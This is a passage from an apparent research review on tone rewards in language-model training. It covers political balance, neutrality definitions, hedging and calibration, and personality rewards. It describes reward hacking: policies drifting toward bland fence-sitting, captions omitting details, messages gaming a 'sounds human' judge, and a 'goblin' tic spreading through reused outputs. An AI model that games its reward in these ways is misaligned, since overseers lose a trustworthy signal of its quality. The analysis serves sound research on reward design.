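| Specific evidence, a measured tone and engagement with strong counterarguments | +2 |

A single GRPO run mixes the two kinds of prompt.

### The case for using two rewards

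Phan and colleagues argue that neither reward works alone. Training only for balance, they write, pushes the model towards caution on every topic, with hedging, refusal and both-sides framing. Training only for helpfulness makes it argue whatever the prompt invites, and the slanted framing remains.

The paper states this as fact, but neither it nor its appendices report a run with only one of the rewards, so the claim is supported only by the reasoning behind the design. It is also unclear which balance reward the claim refers to, because the sentiment reward already includes a second helpfulness grade that should discourage empty answers.

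An invented example shows why this reasoning is plausible. Their scale gives 4 points for an answer in the centre and 2 for one that leans slightly. Suppose the judge rates a substantive answer as central 60% of the time and a bland one 95% of the time, because real arguments give it more to object to, and otherwise rates both as leaning slightly. Without a helpfulness grade, the substantive answer earns 3.2 points on average and the bland one 3.9. The policy would learn to be bland even though nothing in the rubric favours blandness.

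At least one released model has shown the predicted combination. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of the six Claude models tested, at 48.6%, and the lowest helpfulness consistency of any model in the study, at 24.4%. Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. But many other parts of its training could have made it cautious, so this is only weak evidence about tone rewards.

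### Two ways to look balanced while saying little

Phan and colleagues describe two empty styles in the sentiment judge's rubric. One, "encyclopedia prose", is short and generic. A model asked about labor unions might write that they are organisations representing workers, that they have a long history and that opinions of them differ. The answer contains too little for a judge to find a slant.

A response that shows "verdict avoidance" can be long and full of facts. The model might describe the effect of unions on wages, the cost of strikes and the arguments over compulsory membership, then end with a conclusion that would fit almost any topic, such as that unions "remain a significant debate".

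Both styles lose marks for helpfulness. To get full marks, an answer must reach a real conclusion, though it can be a qualified one. For example, it could conclude that unions do the most good where workers have few other employers to choose from, and less where employers already compete for staff.

### Multiplying balance by helpfulness

Adding the points for balance and helpfulness would be simpler than multiplying them, but an answer that says little could then make up for it by being perfectly balanced. The table applies both methods to an invented group of four answers, using the researchers' actual point values.

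| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Sum | Advantage from sum | Product | Advantage from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight lean, real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 5 | +0.58 | 6 | +0.82 |
| Slight lean, real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 5 | +0.58 | 6 | +0.82 |
| Balanced, sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 5 | +0.58 | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced, empty | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.63 |

With addition, GRPO reinforces fence-sitting as strongly as the substantive answers. With multiplication, it doesn't reinforce fence-sitting at all.

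Multiplying the scores instead of adding them also makes balance worth more in a better answer. Correcting a slight lean always adds 2 points when the scores are added. When they are multiplied, it adds 6 points for an answer that reaches a real conclusion, 2 for one that avoids taking a position, and none for an empty answer.

Multiplication has two weaknesses. If every answer in a group is empty, every product is zero and GRPO gets no training signal. The separate helpfulness prompts probably reduce this problem, because their scale still distinguishes a refusal from a heavily hedged attempt. Multiplication also makes the reward depend heavily on the judge recognising a real conclusion, so a policy might learn to end with a sentence that only sounds like one, though no experiment has tested this.

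### Results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They also ran it on Anthropic's public even-handedness test, which uses different prompts.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness, outside test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals, outside test | 4% | 0% |
| Answers that raise opposing views, outside test | 39% | 43% |

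The trained model beat every larger commercial model in the study on both consistency measures. The best of those, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% for sentiment and 87.6% for helpfulness. The trained model also raised opposing views slightly more often than before, so it didn't become more helpful by leaving out counterarguments.

The improvement carried over to requests that training didn't include. On prompts beginning "Argue that", sentiment consistency rose from 20.2% to 60.5%. But some of the test topics, such as gun control, probably also appeared in training.

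A model can also score well by learning its judge's quirks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the training judge, so the researchers used GPT-5.5 for the main results and repeated the test with three other judges. Sentiment consistency rose by 41 points when scored by GPT-5.5, 39 by Gemini, 37 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 by DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model had mainly learned Gemini's quirks, the gain should have been by far the largest under Gemini. However, all four judges used the same rubric and the paper reports no human ratings, so the results can't rule out a weakness they all share.

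A written instruction had much less effect. The researchers added the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, a standing set of instructions that covers even-handedness, to their requests to Claude Opus 4.7. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

Part of that trade-off comes from how the researchers define helpfulness. Under Anthropic's prompt, Claude should end a persuasive piece with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. The helpfulness judge allows a brief caveat but lowers an answer's score for discussing the other side at length. A brief caveat might suit a user who wanted a speech, but a student preparing for a debate might prefer the longer discussion.

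### Whose midpoint?

Skewed anchors produce a skewed midpoint. Suppose political slant runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right. If the left anchor is at −4 and the right anchor is at +8, a policy trained toward the midpoint will learn a slant of +2 and score as perfectly balanced.

Phan and colleagues audited four models as possible writers of anchors. 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs were too alike to be useful, and in about 2% of its right-wing anchors it refused the role or leaned left. They chose Gemini, which wrote clearly different anchors for 94% of topics. They checked that the anchors differed and leaned the intended way, but not that they were equally far from the centre. They also haven't tested anchors written by people.

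Qwen3-14B's stated policy preferences also shifted, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Kamala Harris scores −9.6 and Mitt Romney +9.5. Phan and colleagues call the result more centrist but caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

### A neutrality reward that added detail

In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google (2025) trained for neutrality with a single reward, and the answers became more informative. They adapted Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes without taking part in them. Four writers produced 300 answers on 89 contested topics, and people rated each answer from 0 to 5. The team then trained a reward model on these ratings.

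The reward model was supposed to score neutral but uninformative answers between 2 and 3, below the pass mark of 3 and below informative summaries of both sides.

The researchers first fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on the 132 best answers, then trained it with the reward. The share of answers that passed as neutral was already 97.1% before the reward training, which raised it to 99.1%. The reward training also raised the share with supporting details from 60.3% to 85.2% and cut the share that oversimplified from 31.3% to 8.6%. Without the initial fine-tuning, far fewer answers were neutral, but the reward training still added detail.

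This is the best available evidence that a neutrality reward doesn't inevitably lead to empty answers. It doesn't show that the method is safe under heavy optimisation, because the researchers tried many training settings and kept the best model, which would have excluded any run that drifted into blandness. The final scores also came from automated graders, although the neutrality grader agreed with human labels 95% of the time on the original 300 answers.

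An answer that is good under this policy might still score poorly on Phan and colleagues' rubric. One example in the data, rated 4 out of 5, gives the arguments for and against lowering the US drinking age and reaches no conclusion. The sentiment judge in Political Consistency Training would probably label it verdict avoidance.

### Neutrality as equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed letting the people who disagree judge whether an answer is neutral. A neutral answer is one that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with equal approval rates on both sides. He argued that accuracy alone is not enough, because a writer can mislead readers using only true facts.

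*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formula. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of answer y, from 0 to 1. The method discards any answer for which another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then chooses the remaining answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

In the study, 7,434 Americans rated 1,600 answers about 20 issues. The table gives average approval for three kinds of answer from GPT-5.4, with invented figures for a refusal.

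| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (invented) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| The model's default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| The conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides approve more of the two-paragraph answer, so the rule discards the refusal. This protects against empty neutrality without a separate helpfulness judge.

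The two-paragraph answer was the most neutral by this definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type was the most neutral on more than 15%. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. A few participants complained of false balance, including one who wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

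These answers ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, much like the endings that Phan and colleagues' rubric penalises. Visitors to Arena generally disliked a neutral tone, but their questions covered many subjects, not just divisive political issues. The study measured whether people approved of the answers, not whether they learned anything from them, and its issues were disputes about values. It trained no model, so nobody knows how a policy would exploit predicted approval as a reward.

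### Neutrality that depends on the question

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, built their definition from interviews with experts in fields such as journalism, intelligence and law. Their judge first sorts the prompt by type, then applies the standard for that type:

- If the user asks for one side of an argument, writing it is neutral and refusing is a failure.
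- If the question contains a false or insulting premise, the model should correct it without swinging too far the other way.
- If the user asks what should happen, the model should present the sides without steering.

Treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one is also a failure, as is appealing to "nuance" when the subject isn't complex enough to justify it.

Two experts applied these standards fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The automated judge matched the experts' final verdict on about 86% of 159 test cases. That may be accurate enough for comparing models. But the judge could cause trouble as a training reward if its mistakes, about one case in seven, favour a particular style. The researchers haven't tested it in training.

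The definitions lead to different rewards for the same behaviour:

| Definition | Fair summary of both sides, no verdict | Equal standing for weak and strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Low helpfulness grade | A form of slant |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Ideal, if informative | Widespread moral views can stand beside studies |
| Stray and colleagues | Usually the best answer | Not tested |
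| Goldfarb and colleagues | Right for "should" questions | Failure |

A developer can't settle these disagreements by improving the judge's accuracy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure and reward

Anthropic has rewarded even-handed traits in training since early 2024. Several of these traits call for restraint, such as not pushing people to question their own perspectives. The company also tests its models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic doesn't say that it uses this test score as a reward.

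Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude, when used as the grader, failed those pairs. This is direct evidence that a capable judge can accept empty neutrality, though Anthropic doesn't report how often it happened.

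Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no published details of the grader or the number of prompt pairs for that run.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, from neutral to emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades each answer for five kinds of bias:

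- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering the sides unequally
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI writes that it wanted realistic scenarios for testing and training its models, but it never says that the score is used as a training reward.

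If OpenAI did use these five criteria as a reward, they would do little to prevent bland answers. A polite answer that says almost nothing dismisses nobody, expresses no opinion, gives both sides equally thin coverage and isn't a refusal. This is an inference from the published criteria, and the grader's full instructions may be stricter.

Neutral writing is common in released models. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about Swedish politics. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral, balanced texts. The tasks included opinion pieces and arguments, where users may not have wanted neutrality. Because the study only describes how the models write, it can't show whether a reward made them write that way.

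### When restraint is the right answer

A model that talks to hundreds of millions of people has more influence than any columnist. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters in which brief conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among about a fifth of his supporters. Anthropic's traits reflect a similar concern about influence. Evidence can inform an answer to a question such as whether abortion should be legal, but it can't settle which values should take priority, so a model that gave a verdict would be adding its own preference or its developer's.

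Stray and colleagues' results strengthen this case, since people on both sides mostly approved of answers that set out the arguments without giving a verdict. But the case for withholding a verdict on abortion doesn't justify withholding information about it, and it doesn't extend to whether smoking causes cancer.

A model can only learn that distinction if its training includes both kinds of question. Phan and colleagues removed purely scientific topics with no policy dimension from their training prompts, and Hoffmann and colleagues left out topics with a scientific consensus. Both choices make sense for teaching balance on disputed issues, but it is unclear whether the habit spreads to settled ones. A developer could check by adding plain factual questions to the test set and counting how often the trained model presents the answer as opinion.

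## When a reward increases hedging and when it reduces it

A judge of political balance can reward a model for hedging, but many judges of factual answers score hedged answers lower. Training increases or reduces hedging depending on how the judge scores correct definite claims, incorrect definite claims, and hedged claims.

### A threshold for hedging

Suppose a definite claim earns 1 point if it is right and loses k points if it is wrong, while a hedged claim earns h points either way. If the model's chance of being right is p, a definite claim earns on average

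p − (1 − p) · k

The hedged claim earns more whenever

p < (h + k) / (1 + k)

| Invented judge | h | k | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong claims, few points for hedges | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| Penalty for wrong claims, few points for hedges | 0.2 | 1 | 60% |
| Penalty for wrong claims, many points for hedges | 0.6 | 1 | 80% |
| Same penalty for hedges as for wrong claims | −1 | 1 | 0% (never) |

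Some of this hedging is desirable, since a model with a 30% chance of being right should sound unsure. Hedging becomes a problem when the model can't tell which of its claims are right. Suppose 70% of them are. Under the third judge, definite claims earn 0.4 points on average and hedged claims earn 0.6, so the best policy is to hedge everything. The result is hedging inflation, because the reader learns nothing from hedges attached to every claim. Under the second judge, the same model would earn the most by never hedging.

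### Captions that left things out

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write long image captions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. In the baseline runs, Gemini gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10. Its instructions were to penalise false claims more than omissions, so leaving out a doubtful detail was safer than guessing.

False claims fell quickly as the policy trained, but its captions became much shorter and omitted more of what was in the picture. The average score on a separate captioning benchmark was 69.5 before this training. It fell to 67.9 when the judge had a reference caption to compare with, and to 65.8 when the judge saw only the image. The score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 with the reference caption and 31.1 without it.

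The reference caption may have mattered because without it a judge misses more omissions, and so can't penalise them. In a further check, Gemini examined one set of captions twice and found 0.80 omissions per caption with a human-written reference but only 0.44 without one.

The paper's own method replaces the overall score with a list of errors. The judge finds the differences between the policy's caption and a reference, checks each against the image, and grades any error as minor, medium or major. Under its instructions, false claims are major and omissions are medium. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward instead of full marks, so that a short, non-committal caption can't score well by default.

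Because the weights are explicit, the researchers could vary how much a false claim cost relative to an omission:

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Cost of a false claim relative to an omission | False claims per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

The threshold model predicts this pattern, with silence as the safe option instead of a hedge. There are only three settings, and Gemini was both the training judge and the evaluator, although human experts agreed with 87% of its labels in a sample.

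### The penalty for ambiguous wording

A captioner can also avoid errors by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a fox". *ClaimDiff-RL* treats this as reward hacking when the image is clear. The judge's instructions count it as an error, and a program then applies a further discount:

new reward = reward × exp(−c · max(0, hedges − free quota))

The program counts matches to a fixed list of phrases, such as "possibly", "might be", "appears" and "hard to tell". The constant c is 0.1, and the quota is one unpenalized hedge for every 90 words.

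For example, a 250-word caption with five hedges and a reward of 0.70 exceeds its quota of two by three hedges, so its reward falls to 0.70 × exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.52. A caption of the same length with two hedges and a reward of 0.65 is not penalized, so it now scores higher.

The trained model wrote 0.89 hedges per 100 words with the discount and 1.75 without it. The average with the discount was just under the free quota of about 1.1 per 100 words. False claims and omissions barely changed.

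The discount halved hedging, but these figures don't show that training had increased it, because the paper gives no hedging rate for the model before reinforcement learning or for the runs with an overall score. In those runs, too, the judge was instructed to penalise "strategic hedging", which may be why the policy learned to leave things out instead. The paper measured the increase in caution directly, but only anticipated an increase in hedging.

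The discount also applies whether or not a hedge is justified. Five uses of "possibly" may be reasonable in a response about a blurred photograph, but the program would still cut the reward.

### Judges that mark down uncertainty

The strongest evidence that judges can discourage hedging comes from EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It starts with 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a phrase of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", or a phrase of confidence, and human annotators checked the results. Five LLM judges were given a reference answer and decided whether each version was correct.

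The table covers GPT-4's answers. If the judge's acceptance were a reward of 1 point, these percentages would be the average rewards.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
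| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

*Share of answers that the judge accepted as correct.*

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often than flat ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. With such a judge as the reward, a model would do better to state its guess flatly at any level of doubt, even with only a 10% chance of being right. The fifth judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted hedged answers slightly more often here, but it didn't do so consistently on the Bing chatbot's answers.

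Confident phrasing also lowered acceptance for most of the judges, though much less. GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the correct answers when they were worded emphatically. These judges evidently accepted plain statements most often.

In a second test, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing.

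The effect was larger when the choice wasn't simply between right and wrong. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding phrases of uncertainty to GPT-4o's responses reduced its win rate to 22.8%. As with flattery, the bias can decide a close comparison even if it rarely changes the result when one response is clearly better.

Hedging had almost no effect on people marking a sample of 100 answers for correctness, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. But people may react differently when asked which answer they like. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that, in the preference data used to train reward models, annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty and slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text.

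### Reward models and confident wording

A reward model tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* produced a similar ranking. On average, it scored plain statements at 4.03, emphatically confident ones at 0.82 and uncertain ones at −1.86. The paper also compared models before and after training on human preferences. Those with preference training used more phrases expressing confidence than uncertainty, while the others did the reverse. This is consistent with the reward suppressing hedging, though the models may have differed in other ways.

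*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a related bias in reward models, which tended to favour answers when researchers appended high numerical confidence scores to them.

Newer reward models still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left others direct. They argue that a reward model that knows the subject should rank the four combinations in this order:

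right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models reversed the last pair, scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They found a direction for hedging in each model's hidden states and removed it, much as Xu and colleagues did for other cues. Afterwards, each model still preferred direct answers on questions it could answer correctly, but preferred hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

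A similar method was used on labels of low, medium or high confidence. For one reward model, the correlation between the label it favoured and whether the answer was right rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Removing too much made the correlation vanish, so the method needs tuning for each reward model.

This evidence about reward models is recent, but EMBER's general-purpose judges date from 2023 and 2024. No one appears to have published a retest of EMBER on the 2026 models that developers now use as judges, and GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o differ enough that guessing the result is risky.

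A judge can also penalize "I'm not sure" and still reward vagueness, as the reward models did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. A policy trained with such a judge might learn to make broad claims confidently, although no experiment has tested this combination.

### Why more hedging isn't better calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Increasing or reducing hedging doesn't guarantee this. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, readers can't use the phrase to tell a solid answer from a guess.

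The opposite failure is also possible. In the philosophical essay *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its numbers are perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", a reader who goes by the wording will trust all 50.

A reward for calibration could therefore target either the number or the wording. Most of the work so far targets the number.

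### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 point for a right answer, minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward works out as

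p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so a model earns the most when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.11 if it states 10%. The first term grows with p, so the model also earns more by being right more often. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness made calibration worse, while this reward improved it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning.

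The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns p · (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0 loses almost nothing, so the model does best to give up on any question it would probably get wrong.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn this. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on questions with source texts, after removing some of the texts at random.

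| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Share of questions answered correctly after training.*

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Tan and colleagues also observed models giving up by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty drove accuracy almost to zero on one set of maths problems but barely affected it on another.

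A developer can also choose the threshold directly. Tan and colleagues build on a rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. In the threshold model, this rule sets h = 0 and k = t/(1 − t), so abstaining has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is below t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. Tan and colleagues prove that combining this rule across many thresholds produces rewards that encourage both accuracy and honest confidence.

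If the developer sets the weights well and can check the answers, these rewards remove the incentive to understate or overstate numerical confidence, but not the incentive to hedge in words. Suppose a developer adds a tone judge that gives an extra 0.1 points for cautious phrasing. Caveats don't affect the Brier score, so the policy can state an honest 95%, add caveats and get the bonus every time. These rewards also can't score c on a question such as whether rent control is fair, because it has no right answer.

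### Whether uncertainty words track confidence

A reward for calibrated wording would be easier to build if models already used words such as "probably" and "possibly" consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether they do, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. A model that always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident would count as consistent, even though people don't use the word that way.

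The researchers estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and measuring the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this share over all the sentences containing a given phrase. A phrase's average predicted the model's confidence on new questions from the same set with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the new questions came from a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

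Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, largely because plain statements, which Liu and Cohan counted as one of the phrases, tended to come out at the confident end. When they left plain statements out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A hedge from these models carries some information, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" carries much less. The test measures only how consistent a model is, and a model can consistently make the same mistake.

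Some hedges may not express any particular doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by four recent models with 150 by people. It distinguished markers that limit a claim or point to evidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which only signals that a topic is complex. The models' essays had 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice the rate in the people's essays. The models' essays also ended without a resolution 24% of the time, compared with 2.7% for human experts.

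This looks like hedging inflation, but it can't be linked to a reward, because the study didn't compare models before and after training. The models were also prompted to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which could have encouraged such phrases. A language model did the labelling, and its labels weren't fully checked against those of human annotators.

One alternative is to correct the wording after the model has answered. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) first estimate how confident an answer sounds, then adjust that estimate using data on how often similar-sounding answers were right. Their software looks up hedging phrases that convey the adjusted confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. Across five models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58%. The method can add a hedge to an unreliable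 answer or remove one from a reliable answer, but it doesn't change the policy or what training rewards.

A developer could in principle combine the two approaches by having a judge estimate how confident the wording sounds and using that estimate as c in the Brier score. Needless caveats on a correct answer would then reduce the reward, as would a flat assertion that was wrong. But the estimate would itself be a judgment of tone, so a policy could learn phrases that the judge rates as more or less confident than people do.

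## Rewards for warmth, positivity and personality

Researchers at OpenAI trained an early GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's text eventually turned to a wedding party, evidently the most positive scene that training had found. The transition was usually sensible, but at least once the model broke off a story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

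This is a second-hand anecdote with no published data. If it is accurate, the failure would have been easy to miss, because most of the stories were readable and cheerful, as the reward required, and only someone who read several would have noticed the pattern.

The published experiments on sentiment rewards used small models and fixed classifiers. As described earlier, GPT-2 scored far higher on positivity after such training, and a policy with no limit on how far it could drift from the original model produced stock praise for films. *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* also compared GPT-2's internal workings before and after training, then used the differences to try to make the trained model write negative text again. These experiments are mainly of historical interest, because developers now reward more complicated qualities, such as personality and empathy.

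### How ChatGPT picked up goblins

A reward for personality can produce a much narrower habit than writing about weddings. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked ChatGPT for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

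Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. In this personality, the model was instructed to be a wise mentor with a playful way of talking. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

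The instructions alone could explain part of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of answers as some reports say, and it doesn't show how much higher those answers scored.

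The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. To use invented figures, if the share of answers mentioning goblins tripled from 2% to 6% with the instructions, it would have roughly tripled without them, perhaps from 0.1% to 0.3%.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
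2. Some of the playful answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. Training makes those answers more likely, so the tic appears more often in the model's new answers.
4. Developers reuse some of the new answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts.
5. The model becomes even more comfortable producing the tic.

The fourth step could spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality, since a model trained to imitate an answer learns its wording with or without the playful instructions. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This makes the explanation plausible, but the company does not report a comparison run without the reward or without the reused answers.

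The exposure formula from the maths experiments is also relevant to this loop. In that formula, the danger from a flaw depends partly on how often the starting model triggers it. Each round of reuse raises that rate, so the same small bias in the reward reinforces more outputs in the next round.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. Removing a faulty reward therefore doesn't remove what earlier models have already learned from it and passed on to later ones.

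The signal in this case scored a style of talking, so it was a tone judge in the broad sense. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of program produced the score.

### Training a model to sound human

OpenAI could measure the goblin tic by counting a word, but *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger problem that a word count would not have caught. The team was building a companion chatbot from Qwen3-32B at the start-up NatureSelect, and used two tone judges as rewards, one for sounding human and one for empathy.

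For the first, they initially prompted a leading general-purpose model to decide whether a person or a machine had written a message, and rewarded the policy when the verdict was "human". The reward kept rising while the messages became odder. One began by asking "Secular morality?" twice and ended "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation was that the broken-up ending showed overwhelming emotion, which a machine would have struggled to imitate.

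The researchers collected such messages as a set of hard cases and tested several judges on them, as well as on an ordinary mix of human and machine messages:

| Judge | Ordinary messages | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge that sees only the message | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge that sees the whole conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

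*Share of messages that the judge classified correctly.*

The three prompted models, among the best available in late 2025, did no better than a coin toss would on an evenly mixed set. The researchers describe their prompting effort as moderate, so a better prompt or a newer model might score higher. The last two rows are judges that the researchers trained on messages whose source they knew. For the judge that sees the whole conversation, they replaced the last human reply in some dialogues with a machine's. They also swapped users' last messages between dialogues, so that the judge had to check whether a reply fitted what came before.

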